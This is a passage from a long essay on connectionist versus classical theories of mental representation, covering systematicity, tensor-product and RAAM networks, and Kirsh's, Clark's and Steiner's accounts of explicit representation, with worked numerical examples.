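The two sentences have different grids, so four units can represent either one without confusion. To find who does the loving in the first sentence, we multiply each row of its grid by the lover vector, entry by entry, and add the products. The top row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the bottom row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. Dividing both by 2, which is the lover vector multiplied by itself in the same way, gives (2, 1), or John. Mary's contribution cancels because the two role vectors are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The same procedure with the beloved vector gives (1, 3), or Mary.

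Each of these steps is a weighted sum, which a single layer of units can compute. Extraction therefore takes little computation, but only for a process whose weights match the roles. A process that takes only the left-hand number in each row gets (3, 4) from both sentences. This is the sum of the vectors for John and Mary, so it can be used to identify who is involved but not who loves whom.

The choice of role vectors also affects whether John is physically present as a separate part of the grid. If the lover role is (1, 0) and the beloved role is (0, 1), the grid for "John loves Mary" has a top row of 2, 1 and a bottom row of 1, 3. John occupies the left-hand column and Mary the right-hand one, like two words in different places on a page. This grid carries the same information as the earlier one, because a fixed set of weighted sums converts either into the other.

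Lormand concludes that tensor-product models use representations with syntactic parts, and so support the classical view. This is easy to accept for the grid with separate columns. But in the mixed grid, every unit's activity depends on both John and Mary, so to find classical parts there, we would have to count each of the patterns added together as a literal part of the sum.

### Parts that are present and parts that a process can recover

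Tim van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) addressed the charge that connectionist representations lack this kind of structure. In a 1990 article, he distinguished two ways of building a complex representation. In concatenative compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. In functional compositionality, reliable general procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, but the whole need not contain them. Van Gelder argued that the classical theory requires concatenation, while networks can have representations that are compositional only in the functional sense.

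Gödel numbering, a technique from mathematical logic, gives a clear case of functional compositionality without concatenation. Suppose John is 1, loves is 2 and Mary is 3, and these numbers are used in word order as the exponents of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No part of the numeral 2,250 stands for John. But 2,250 can be divided evenly by 2 only once, so anyone who knows the scheme can work out that the first word is "John".

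This resembles Marr's numerals, which carry the same information but make different parts easy to use. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that the distance between two classical representations depends on how many computational steps it takes to derive one from the other, but they did not use this to measure how explicit a part is. Andy Clark later argued that the whole dispute overlooked processing.

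Functional compositionality is a weak requirement if any procedure for recovering a representation's parts will do, however long it takes. Networks that can use a representation's structure without extracting its parts at all are more interesting.

### Chalmers's experiment

Chalmers tried to build such a network in 1990. He expected classicists to grant that a vector can encode the structure of a sentence, but to ask whether anything can use that structure without first turning the vector back into words. If nothing can, any processing that depends on the structure operates on the words, and the vector only stores them.

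His sentences all had the form "John loves Michael" or "Michael is loved by John". Five names and five verbs gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He compressed them with a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, a type of network that Jordan Pollack had designed. It had 39 input units, a middle layer of 13 units and 39 output units. Each word had a code of 13 numbers, so three words filled the inputs.

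Training adjusts the RAAM's weights until its outputs reproduce its inputs. The input has to pass through the 13 middle units, so their activity becomes a compressed version of the three words. The connections into the middle layer then serve as an encoder, and those out of it as a decoder.

The encoder compresses an active sentence in one round. For a passive sentence, it first compresses "is loved" and "by John" separately, adding an empty slot to each to make three items. It then compresses "Michael" together with the two results. Every sentence becomes a vector of 13 numbers, whatever its length.

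Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to convert the vector for an active sentence into the vector for the corresponding passive. This network never received the words. He checked its outputs by running them through the decoder, and he modelled the change from passive to active in the same way.

| Task | Training set | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
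| Compress a sentence and restore it | All 250 sentences | The same 250 | 100% |
| Turn active into passive | 75 pairs | 50 new active sentences | 100% |
| Turn passive into active | 75 pairs | 50 new passive sentences | 100% |

The transformation networks also learned their training pairs, but their results on the new sentences are more informative. Chalmers points out that a network that had only memorised the 75 training pairs should have done no better than chance on the other 50. The networks must have learned something general about how the vectors encode subjects, verbs and objects.

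The test was easier than a score of 100% suggests, however, because the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, including the 100 that were new to the transformation networks. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers found that the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when he trained it on a random sample. That later paper attributed this to the codes he had chosen for the words, and showed that a RAAM could reach 100% on his original sentences. So the network's ability to use the structure of a new sentence depended partly on how Chalmers had coded the words before training.

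Robert Hadley, a computer scientist, reviewed six connectionist models in 1994, including those of Chalmers and Smolensky. He asked whether they could handle a word in a grammatical position where it had never appeared in training, as people often can. None of the six clearly showed this ability. Chalmers's 75 randomly chosen pairs almost certainly included every name both as the person performing the action and as the person receiving it. His result therefore shows that a network can combine familiar words in familiar positions, a weaker kind of systematicity than Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

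### Whether an absent part can cause anything

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with an objection that also applies to Chalmers's vectors. A classical constituent of a representation must actually occur whenever that representation does, as the word "John" occurs whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". But when the four units in the tensor-product example have the values 3, 1, 4 and −2, the vector (2, 1) need not occur anywhere. It would occur if some process multiplied the grid by the lover vector, but until then it is only a possible state, so it doesn't cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such parts cannot explain why a system treats the sentence as one about John.

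The arithmetic makes the objection look stronger. If we read the same grid with the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), we get (3, 4) and (1, −2), neither of which stands for anyone. We could split the grid in endless other ways, and the four numbers give us no reason to prefer the split into John and Mary.

Chalmers's network seems to be a counterexample to the conclusion, if not to the premise about causes. When the subject of the active sentence changes from John to someone else, the 13 numbers change, and the new name follows "by" in the passive output. The whole vector causes the output. To explain this, we need only say that differences in the vector that correspond to different subjects have the right effects, without adding a separate John-part that has effects of its own. The explanation must also include the weights of the transformation network, because they determine which differences in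 the vector matter. Splitting the vector looked arbitrary when we considered the vector alone, but it is not arbitrary given how the network responds to those differences.

Chalmers's vectors may have had explicit parts. Imre Balogh analysed them in 1994 and concluded that particular units did stand for particular constituents. If he was right, Fodor and McLaughlin could accept the result without changing their view. The accuracy scores also don't rule out that the transformation network separated out the words in its own middle layer, which would be a kind of unpacking.

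Another experiment with compressed sentences shows how hard it is to say when a part is explicit. The usual decoder extracted one word at a time. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes a second network trained to produce all the words of a sentence at once from its vector. This network got every word right in 81% of the sentences it had not trained on, and its errors usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb. It could mostly recover the words in a single pass, while the usual decoder needed several steps to get them from the same vector.

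Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a network without explicit parts that happens to behave systematically does not explain why minds must be systematic. Smolensky could wire a network to represent one thing's relation to another if and only if it represents the reverse. But he could just as easily wire it to represent the first relation if and only if it represents something unrelated, such as the last of the Mohicans. Hadley doubted that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct.

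Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes from this that systematicity in humans is an accident. The relevant test is whether a system would become systematic under any reasonable conditions of development. He admitted that connectionists had no account of development that could settle this. But classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Symbols with parts make it easy to achieve, but a programmer could easily write a classical program whose grammar allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John".

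He also thinks connectionists could accept the other side of the dilemma. Even if networks turn out to handle sentence structure by implementing a classical system, connectionism as a whole would not be a theory of implementation, since perception, memory and the control of movement may depend much less on such structure. He compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to behaviourists who insist that any theory of mind either ignores conditioning or merely implements behaviourism.

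Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that were supposed to meet the challenge, but by then no leading classicist had conceded in print that any of them did. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution. In Smolensky's theory, the vectors encode classical tree structures that explain the facts about thought without causing anything. Fodor could not see how the trees could explain those facts if they caused nothing.

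### Systematic generalisation in recent networks

The networks of 1990 had vocabularies of a dozen or so words. Language models, which are far larger networks trained to predict text, allow a more serious test of the third premise. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) returned to active and passive sentences. English speakers know that whatever can be the object of "hit" in an active sentence can be its subject in a passive one. They also know the more abstract rule that this relation holds whichever verb is used and whatever roles the verb assigns. The models in the study, which were small by present standards, could learn a new noun from active sentences and use it in passive ones when they had seen the verb in both forms. They failed when only the abstract rule would help, and tended to rely on word order instead.

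Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reported more favourable results in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained ordinary networks, with no built-in symbols, on tasks built from a shared set of components, then tested them on combinations left out of training. With more data and larger networks, the networks came to perform well on the new combinations, as long as the training tasks covered the range of possible combinations well enough.

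This is evidence against the strong form of the third premise, that a network without a classical design should have arbitrary gaps in what it can do. It is also a small part of the account of development that Chalmers said was missing, since it identifies conditions under which training reliably produces a systematic network. It does not affect the first premise, which is about people and animals.

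A classicist could still claim that successful networks merely implement a classical system. Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that when a network generalised, the components of its task were linearly decodable from its hidden units, just as John and Mary can be decoded from the tensor-product grid. The classicist could say that the network had learned to build symbols with parts. Van Gelder's distinction suggests a more cautious description. A decoder can recover components that are not physically separate, and its success does not establish that the network extracts them the same way.

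In *Whither Symbols in the Era of Advanced Neural Networks?* (2025), Thomas Griffiths and colleagues addressed the second premise. They argued that modern networks combine ideas and learn quickly, so these abilities, once among the best evidence that human thought is symbolic, no longer give much reason to think it is. But they noted that networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as human language. Some of a network's systematicity may therefore come from the structure of the sentences in its training data. Children also learn from structured sentences, but from far fewer of them, so the explanation of how a language model becomes systematic may not apply to people.

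## 1990 to 1998: explicitness defined by the work a system must do

Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for the parts of a thought in the physical state itself, while Chalmers looked at what another network could do with that state. They disagreed partly about what makes a part explicit. In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh took up this question in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" He described computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. When someone works out that the cube root of 125 is 5, they turn a description that is not explicitly about 5 into one that is. Kirsh asked whether we can say precisely how the two descriptions differ.

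### Words on a page

According to Steiner, Kirsh warned against taking printed words as the model for explicitness in the mind. He listed four properties of a printed word:

- It has a definite, visible location.
- It keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence.
- It has a definite meaning.
- Its meaning is available at once to anyone who knows the language.

Location, mobility and definite meaning are features of the code, whereas availability depends on the reader. Under what Kirsh called the structural view, explicitness depends only on the code, and information is explicit if it is plainly visible there. Under the process view, information is explicit if the system can readily access it. The two views usually agree about printed words, because a literate person who can see a word can also read it.

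Kirsh argued that in other cases our intuitions conflict. An example from his later work is the sentence "Police police police police police", which means that police who are policed by other police also police police. Every word is in plain view, but most readers have to work out the meaning. "Thieves detectives chase fear prison" has the same grammar but is easier, because its different words help readers tell the nouns from the verbs. The police sentence is explicit on the structural view but not on the process view.

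The opposite conflict arises when someone hears a sound and immediately points to its source. Kirsh thought nobody would doubt that this person knows explicitly where the sound came from, even if they could not describe the place nearly as accurately in words. The knowledge consists in being ready to turn or point. It is available at once, but nothing about the case suggests that the brain contains an item with clear boundaries, like a printed word.

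Kirsh held that explicitness depends more on how quickly a system can access and use information than on how the information is laid out. He still seems to have given structure some role. Steiner reads him as requiring a distinct physical state for explicitness, but denying that such a state is enough.

### Constant time

Kirsh took his standard of speed, constant time, from computer science. A procedure runs in constant time if the number of steps it needs does not grow with the amount of data it works on. If a program keeps a thousand names in numbered slots, it can go straight to slot 700 as quickly as to slot 7. If each name instead comes with directions to the next, a program that starts at the beginning must follow 699 directions to reach the 700th name.

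In Steiner's summary, Kirsh replaced the four properties of printed words with four conditions on processing:

1. The system can easily separate the symbol from other symbols.
2. It can trivially identify the symbol and its meaning.
3. It can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol is small enough to fit within the attention span of whatever operates on it.
4. The information that the symbol explicitly encodes depends on which processes it activates in constant time.

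Under the fourth condition, the same symbol can explicitly encode different things for different readers. Someone who has learned the multiplication tables may think of seven eights on seeing 56, while a child who can only count will not. The first condition allows symbols to overlap physically. In Smolensky's mixed grid, every unit's activity depends on both John and Mary, but a layer of units with the right weights can separate them in one step.

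That step takes constant time only because the units work in parallel. A conventional processor that does one multiplication at a time would need more steps if the vectors for the names were longer, while the layer of units would still need only one. So whether the grid meets Kirsh's criterion depends on the hardware that reads it.

A more basic problem with the criterion is that constant time is a property of a procedure over inputs of many sizes, but a single brain state has only one size. We cannot say whether the time taken to read it is constant without saying which larger states to compare it with. The criterion also ignores how large the constant is. A procedure that always takes an hour passes, while searching an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it fails because longer lists need more comparisons, even though a list of a million names needs only about twenty.

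### Five and the fifth root of 3,125

Kirsh later described explicitness as a matter of degree. The less computation a creature C must perform to extract information I from a representation R, the more explicitly R encodes I for C. The amount of computation needed depends on R, I and C together.

His example was the number 5. The numeral "5" gives the number directly to anyone who reads decimal. "The fifth root of 3,125" refers to the same number, since 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125, but a creature must usually calculate to find that out. The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5, and finding that out takes even more work.

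A creature that knows only how to multiply could look for a root by trying 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. Raising a number to the fifth power takes four multiplications, so finding the fifth root takes 16. Raising a number to the seventeenth power takes 16 multiplications, so finding the seventeenth root takes 64.

Kirsh then imagined a creature that has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth. It can look up either number and get the answer without multiplying. The symbols on the page have not changed, but they encode 5 much more explicitly for this creature. This holds only for powers in the table, so the creature has to calculate again if it meets 3,814,697,265,625, the eighteenth power of 5.

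Another creature might know a rule instead of a table. The fifth and seventeenth powers of a whole number always end in the same digit as the number itself. For example, 2⁵ is 32, 3⁵ is 243 and 7⁵ is 16,807. If this creature knows that the root is a whole number below ten, it can read the answer off the last digit.

| What the creature knows | "5" | "The fifth root of 3,125" | "The 17th root of 762,939,453,125" |
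|---|---|---|---|
| How to multiply | Reads it | 16 multiplications | 64 multiplications |
| The powers of 5 up to the 17th | Reads it | Looks it up | Looks it up |
| The last-digit rule | Reads it | Reads the last digit | Reads the last digit |

The work C must do is best read as depending on the methods C actually has. Any creature that can learn the rule could avoid doing 64 multiplications, so if the measure assumed whichever existing method takes the least work, the differences between creatures would largely disappear, and there would be little reason to mention C.

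Practice and the senses can also change how much work a system must do to extract information. Kirsh suggested that experienced wine tasters immediately grasp flavours that beginners would find difficult, and that a highly parallel system such as human vision may quickly take in from a picture what it would get only slowly from a description.

The measure does not test whether R contains the information. For example, every entry in the memorised table is a power of 5, so if the creature only ever meets roots that are in the table, it could answer "5" without reading the question. It would need almost no work, but a blank card would serve it equally well. To find out how much R contributes, we have to compare how well C does with R and without it. Machine-learning researchers later built this comparison into their measure of usable information.

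### What Hadley's objections leave standing

Robert Hadley replied to Kirsh in 1995, denying that Kirsh had shown our use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused or inconsistent. He also argued that the constant-time criterion is far too strict, because it excludes virtually every sentence of natural language.

Sentences would fail a requirement that representations be readable in constant time, because a reader has to look at every word and longer sentences take longer. Yet "The cat is on the mat" is a very clear case of explicit representation.

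Kirsh could reply that short sentences fit within a reader's attention span. The sentence about the cat would meet this test, but so would "Police police police police police", which is one word shorter. A limit on length therefore does not separate sentences that people understand at once from those they have to puzzle out.

The measure of degree can separate them, since most readers need little work to extract the information from the sentence about the cat and much more for the one about the police. Hadley's objection therefore counts against constant time as the dividing line, but not against the idea that explicitness depends on work. However, there may then be no dividing line. How much work is too much will depend on what the creature needs the information for and how soon.

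Hadley's complaint about inconsistency also has some merit. A person could reasonably say, without contradiction, that the police sentence states its meaning explicitly and is hard to read, just as a town can be near for a driver and far for a walker. Kirsh's examples show that "explicit" has more than one use, and his measure makes one of those uses precise. Hadley's own definitions were meant to keep most of our firm intuitions about ordinary cases.

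Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, tried to combine the structural and process views. They set three conditions for explicit information, keeping a requirement about structure but treating explicitness as a continuous dimension. They complained that earlier accounts had little connection with psychology, and tested their conditions against studies of learning, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on children.

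Karmiloff-Smith had found that children often master a skill before they can use the knowledge in it for anything else. For example, young children who could draw a man fluently could make only limited changes when she asked them to draw a man who does not exist. It is natural to say that their knowledge of how to draw a man became more explicit as they grew older. A combined view can explain this by saying both that the child forms separate representations of the parts and that other processes can then use those representations with little computation.

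Kirsh's measure is compatible with such a requirement. We can first ask whether a vehicle carries the information, and then how much work a given consumer must do to extract it. This also resolves the problem of the blank card, which fails the first test because it carries no information about the answer.

### Counting reads

To compare exactly how much work it takes to answer different questions, we need to decide what counts as a step. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) does this for an idealised memory of one-bit cells, where the work of answering a question is the number of cells the system has to read.

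A two-bit memory shows how much the arrangement of the cells can matter. One system stores the bits *x* and *y* as they are. Another stores *y* in its second cell, but its first cell holds 1 if *x* and *y* differ and 0 if they are the same. Both memories carry the same information, and both systems can answer every question about the bits correctly. But the first system can find *x* with one read, while the second must read both cells and compare them. If *y* is as likely to be 0 as 1, and independent of *x*, a consumer that can read only one cell of the second memory gets no information about *x*, even though the two cells together determine it.

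Wu mainly studies a learner that gradually rules out possibilities and has to answer questions about whole groups of them. For example, a detective with 20 suspects might have to say whether everyone in any group of them has an alibi. One bit per suspect is enough to store the facts, but a question about all 20 then takes 20 reads. To save reads, the detective could divide the suspects into blocks and keep a cell for every possible combination of suspects within a block, recording whether everyone in that combination has an alibi. Answering a question then takes at most one read per block.

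| Blocks | Most reads per question | Cells stored | Most cells that one new alibi can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 124 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,046 | 512 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

Wu proves that with *N* possibilities and at most *r* reads per question, the storage needed is roughly *r* × 2^(*N*/*r*) cells, so no scheme could improve on these figures by more than a constant factor. The creature that memorised the powers of 5 makes the same kind of trade-off, using more memory and learning the table beforehand so that it can calculate less later. A measure that counts only the work done at the moment of use leaves out this memory and learning.

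These results give a precise measure of work, but it differs slightly from Kirsh's. Wu counts only reads and allows unlimited computation between them. By this measure, finding the fifth root of 3,125 takes no more work than reading the description, because the multiplication isn't counted. Kirsh's measure has to count the multiplication as well.

Another limitation is that someone has to decide what counts as a cell and a read in the system under study. Wu warns against equating a neuron with a bit, or a whole pass through a neural network with one read. The choice is fairly clear for a digital memory, but for a brain the number of steps could change greatly depending on whether a step is one neuron's firing or the response of a whole area.

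Wu also separates what a state means from how much work it takes to use. A state's content depends on the operations the system itself has for answering questions, not on what an outside analyst could decode. Two systems can therefore have exactly the same content while their consumers have to do very different amounts of work.

### Clark on code and process

The philosopher Andy Clark applied ideas of this kind to neural networks in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992). Classicists held that thinking requires symbols in an inner code, and many connectionists were proud that their networks had none. Clark argued that neither side was clear about what a code or symbol is, because both neglected how processing helps determine whether a structured code is present. He drew on Kirsh and on Chalmers's experiment with active and passive sentences, and concluded that we cannot separate the code from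 the processes that use it.

Jeffrey Elman built a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, using units that keep a record of what came before. Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, his review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, that each occurrence of a word produces its own internal pattern, because the pattern also reflects the context. Someone searching these patterns would find no single fixed symbol that meant "boy". But a later process whose weights ignored the differences due to context could treat all the patterns for "boy" alike, and they would then work as one symbol for that process.

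Clark, as quoted by Steiner, gave explicitness two dimensions: how easily a system can use the information and in how many ways. Kirsh mentions people who can recall a telephone number only with the phone in their hand. They can easily dial the number, but they cannot say it aloud or compare it with another number. A written number is easy to use for all three tasks.

Clark's proposal can be restated in terms of Kirsh's measure by finding how much computation each process that might use a state needs to extract information from it. The information is easy for a given process to use if that process needs little computation to extract it, and it has many uses if this is true of many processes. A single number for the whole system would not distinguish ease of use from number of uses.

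The two dimensions also describe in more detail the direct instruction in Cummins's chess program, which the interpreter could read but the chess player could not. On Clark's view, we could say that the instruction was about as easy to use as information can be, but could be used in about as few ways as possible, since the interpreter could only carry it out.

Steiner has three objections to this way of defining explicitness, which he attributes to Clark, Kirsh and the philosopher Hugh Clapin. The first is that it confuses a fact about the representation with a fact about the system's abilities. He thinks explicit content should be defined by how it is physically present, whereas these philosophers define it by how easily the system can access it. This objection is weak on its own, because it assumes that explicitness is a fact about the representation alone, which is the point in dispute.

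Steiner also argues that the definition excludes early visual states, which only a few specialised processes can use. These states are physically distinct and affect what happens next, so he thinks they should count as explicit. This is a problem if explicitness requires both easy access and a wide range of uses by the whole system, but not for Kirsh's measure, since C can be a later stage of vision. The state can then be explicit for that stage without being explicit for the person.

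His remaining objection, the strongest, is that a network stores much of what it has learned in its connection weights, including information it is not currently using. If easy access is enough for explicitness, this stored knowledge is explicit even when nothing in the network's current activity carries it. That removes the difference between having a thought and being able to have it. Clark's two dimensions do not mark this difference, but a definition could do so by also requiring a vehicle to be active at the time. Kirsh seems to have kept some requirement of this kind.

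On Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it then contains a distinct physical structure that has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have sharp spatial boundaries, and its units can also belong to other representations. But two contents cannot both be explicit at the same time if exactly the same units carry them.

In Smolensky's mixed grid, all four units carry both John and Mary. Neither name seems to be explicit on Steiner's definition, because their vehicles overlap completely, but both are explicit on Kirsh's measure for a layer of units with the right weights.

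However, the definition depends on processing more than it appears to. Steiner allows us to tell overlapping vehicles apart by when they are active, what they are connected to and which other vehicles they project to. These are partly facts about the rest of the system. The same pattern could therefore be a distinct vehicle in one brain but not in another that processed it differently.

Stich complained that Clark's book makes claims about representation in almost every chapter without saying what representation is, and the complaint applies to the whole approach. If a network slowly learns to recognise a pattern, it is unclear when it begins to represent the pattern, whether it does so to a greater degree as it improves, and what would count as misrepresenting it. How easily a system can extract information does not settle these questions, because information can be very easy to extract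 and false. Someone who accepts Clark's account of explicitness still needs a theory like Millikan's or Dretske's to determine what a state represents.

### Whether the dispute over networks survives

If Clark is right, the classical–connectionist dispute might seem to have been a mistake. The two sides asked whether networks contain explicit parts, as if the networks' states alone could settle this, but there is nothing to disagree about unless someone specifies the process that uses those states. In Smolensky's mixed grid, for example, John is explicit for a process that weights the numbers by the lover role, but not for one that reads only the left-hand numbers.

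But a real brain or network has particular processes, so we can ask whether the parts of a sentence are explicit for those processes. The answer depends on the system, just as whether a shop is within walking distance depends on the walker, but there is still a correct answer for each system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's case also rested partly on a claim about processing, since they required the operations of a classical system to respond to the structure of its symbols.

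Much of the dispute then more plausibly becomes a question about which operations are easy for which systems. Some connectionists had already argued this way, and Kirsh examined their argument in an earlier essay, "Putting a Price on Cognition" (1987). These connectionists claimed that variables, such as the *x* in "*x* loves Mary" that any name can replace, are hard to build into a network, and inferred that variables are probably less important in thinking than classical theories assume. But one could just as well conclude that if people find it easy to reason with variables, the brain is probably not the kind of network in which variables are hard to build.

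Each side could point to operations that its own kind of system did easily. Classical symbols make it easy to find part of a complex structure, copy it and put it somewhere else. According to Stich, this also makes it easier to solve a problem by breaking it into smaller ones, which was difficult for the networks of the time. Networks are good at satisfying many constraints at once, which Clark thought could help explain how people decide what to believe, since almost anything a person knows may be relevant. Fodor himself thought classical theories had failed to explain this, and Clark considered it unfair of him to reject connectionism for having trouble with a different feature of thought.

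Clark's comparison needed evidence as well as argument. Stich cites work by Brian McLaughlin and Ted Warfield, who found that classical pattern-recognition systems were about as accurate as the networks of the time and learned much faster. Networks have since become far better at this than those classical systems. This change illustrates that such questions are empirical, and that the answers can depend on size and training as well as basic design.

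Chalmers's experiment fits this approach, since it showed that one network needed little computation to use the structure of his sentences for one purpose, turning active into passive. It did not show whether using that structure to answer questions about who loved whom would also have taken little computation. A classicist and a connectionist could agree on which operations to test and compare how much computation each required.

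Even if classicists and connectionists agreed on how much work a system must do, they would still disagree about whether the parts of a representation are really there and cause what the system does. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted to answer that question. Hadley likewise thought the debate between the two camps remained meaningful under his definitions.

Smolensky's grids show that there can be a real difference here. In the version with separate columns, John is in the left-hand column as (2, 1) and Mary is in the right-hand column as (1, 3). In the mixed version, the rows are (3, 1) and (4, −2). A layer of units with suitable weights can extract either name from either grid in one step. Now suppose that damage sets the top left number to zero:

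| | Name in the lover role | Name in the beloved role |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage, either grid | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| After damage to the separate grid | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |
| After damage to the mixed grid | 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 3 |

Damage to the separate grid changes John but not Mary, while the same damage to the mixed grid changes both. So two states can carry the same information, and require the same work from the same kind of reader, but differ in whether a change to a single unit can affect one part without affecting the other. Kirsh's measure does not capture this difference. Someone who thinks that a constituent must be a separate cause can reasonably say that only the separate grid has constituents.

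Whether something is a symbol still depends on more than its structure. Steiner quotes Stich's argument that a brain state's syntactic properties are relational, because they depend on how the state interacts causally with other states. The left-hand column of the separate grid is a constituent of the system only if other processes treat it as a unit. If they always used all four numbers together, its separate position would make no difference to how the system reasoned.

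Separate causes might also help explain why minds are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question. If a system can extract John's role with little work, it can use that role easily, but this doesn't explain why the system developed that way. Clark suggested that people might acquire systematicity, partly by learning a language that is itself systematic. Stich notes that Clark offered this as a possibility and did not claim to have proved it.

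Wu gives a more exact answer for idealised memories. A system that gives the right answers for every combination of facts must distinguish those facts in how it works, but it need not store each one in its own cell. Separate cells become necessary under further conditions, such as when each new fact may change only one bit and the final state must not depend on the order in which the facts arrive. By contrast, almost any arbitrary code of the shortest possible length would have to change about half its bits, on average, for each new fact. A classicist could use this result to argue that a mind needs physically separate constituents, but would first have to show that learning in the brain works under similar limits.

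## 1991 to 1999: what the environment contributes

How much work a system must do to use information can also depend on where the system is. A visitor looking for the church in a town with only one can walk towards the spire, but seeing a spire helps much less in a town with ten churches. During the 1990s, researchers who built robots or watched people at work argued that earlier theories had neglected this. Some concluded that minds need far fewer internal representations than most cognitive scientists supposed.

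The environment could matter to representation in three ways. It could help determine what a system's internal state is about. It could determine whether that state is enough for the task, as the sight of a spire can be enough to find the way when there is only one spire in the area. Or it could hold part of the representation, as a shopping list holds what a shopper would otherwise have to remember. "Representation depends on the environment" can mean any of these, and an argument for one may not support the others.

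### What a state is about

The best-known argument that surroundings affect content comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart, so Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water" (ignoring the water in Oscar's own body). But Oscar was talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's words refer to, and other philosophers extended this to thoughts.

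Oscar and his double need the same computation to recognise the liquid, ask for it or drink it. Twin Earth is therefore an argument about content, and gives no reason to think that explicitness depends on the environment. It also raises a worry, which *It Is What You Think* quotes from Dretske, that even if an event in the brain has a meaning, the meaning may not help explain what the event does. Oscar and his double move in the same way, though their thoughts differ in content. One answer is that content helps explain what people achieve as well as how they move. Oscar's thought helps explain how he gets H₂O, which his double never gets.

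### Brooks's robots and Kirsh's reply

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots should do without a central model of the world. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build such a model, planned with it and only then moved. This was slow, and the model was often wrong. Brooks built his robots in layers, each linking sensing directly to an activity such as wandering or avoiding obstacles. One layer could override another's signals, but no part of the robot held a description of the whole scene. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could perceive and move than to get from those animals to human reasoning.

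In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. He described how a robot like Brooks's might collect drink cans. The module that moves the hand takes over when the camera image stops moving and contains a streak of red, so no other module has to send it a message that the robot has reached a can.

Kirsh did not think such robots lack representations altogether. Their wires carry signals that covary with edges and other features of the scene, so the robots have many representations if covariation is enough for representation. He took Brooks to be rejecting symbols that a system can combine and manipulate, and he recast the dispute as one about concepts. As Kirsh put it, Brooks's challenge was that 97% of human activity might need no concepts.

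Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a lot without them. He gave the example of a robot in a building where every door has right-angled corners. The robot might find the doors by looking only for a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. This works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door.

If the building has 20 doors and someone hangs 20 door-sized paintings, half of the things the robot treats as doors are now walls, though its camera and circuits are unchanged. To tell them apart, it would have to check something else, such as whether there is a handle. The state that registers the two corners used to give the robot a door's location with almost no processing, but now more processing is needed. Kirsh's measure of explicitness therefore also has to take the creature's surroundings into account.

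Someone who thinks that explicitness depends only on the state could reply that the state only ever represented corners. It would then represent corners just as explicitly after the paintings go up, and only the inference from corners to doors would have become unreliable. But the robot never makes that inference, because it has no separate state for doors and steers directly by the corners. Whether the state represented doors or corners is the same kind of question as whether the frog's state represents food or something small and dark.

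Kirsh called behaviour "situation-determined" when the surroundings provide enough cues to determine what to do next. Jigsaw puzzles come close. A player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player need not look ahead. But someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups are needed and how to fit everything on the tray, and cues in the kitchen are not enough to settle this. Kirsh expected the same difficulty wherever people must predict what others will do, prepare for dangers they cannot yet perceive, take advice phrased from no particular point of view, or produce something new, such as a sentence or a tune.

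Brooks thought that searching an organised memory would usually take too long to guide action. Kirsh answered that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and nobody doubts that speaking involves concepts. His example shows that conceptual processing can be fast, but not how much human activity depends on it. Neither he nor Brooks had measured that, and the 97% figure was meant to provoke.

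### The robot cricket

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the song of a male of her own species and ignoring other sounds. Barbara Webb built a robot to test whether a mechanism could do this more simply than by first identifying the song, then working out its direction, and then sending a command to the legs. Webb used a robot because it has to deal with a real sound field, whereas in a simulation the programmer has to decide which features of the sound to include.

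Crickets have their ears on their front legs, with an air-filled tube between them. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and through the tube from the other side. The two waves reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on where the sound comes from, so the eardrum nearer a singing male vibrates more strongly. Because the length of the tube is fixed, this works well only for sounds close to the pitch of the male's song. The ears therefore filter out many irrelevant sounds before any neuron fires.

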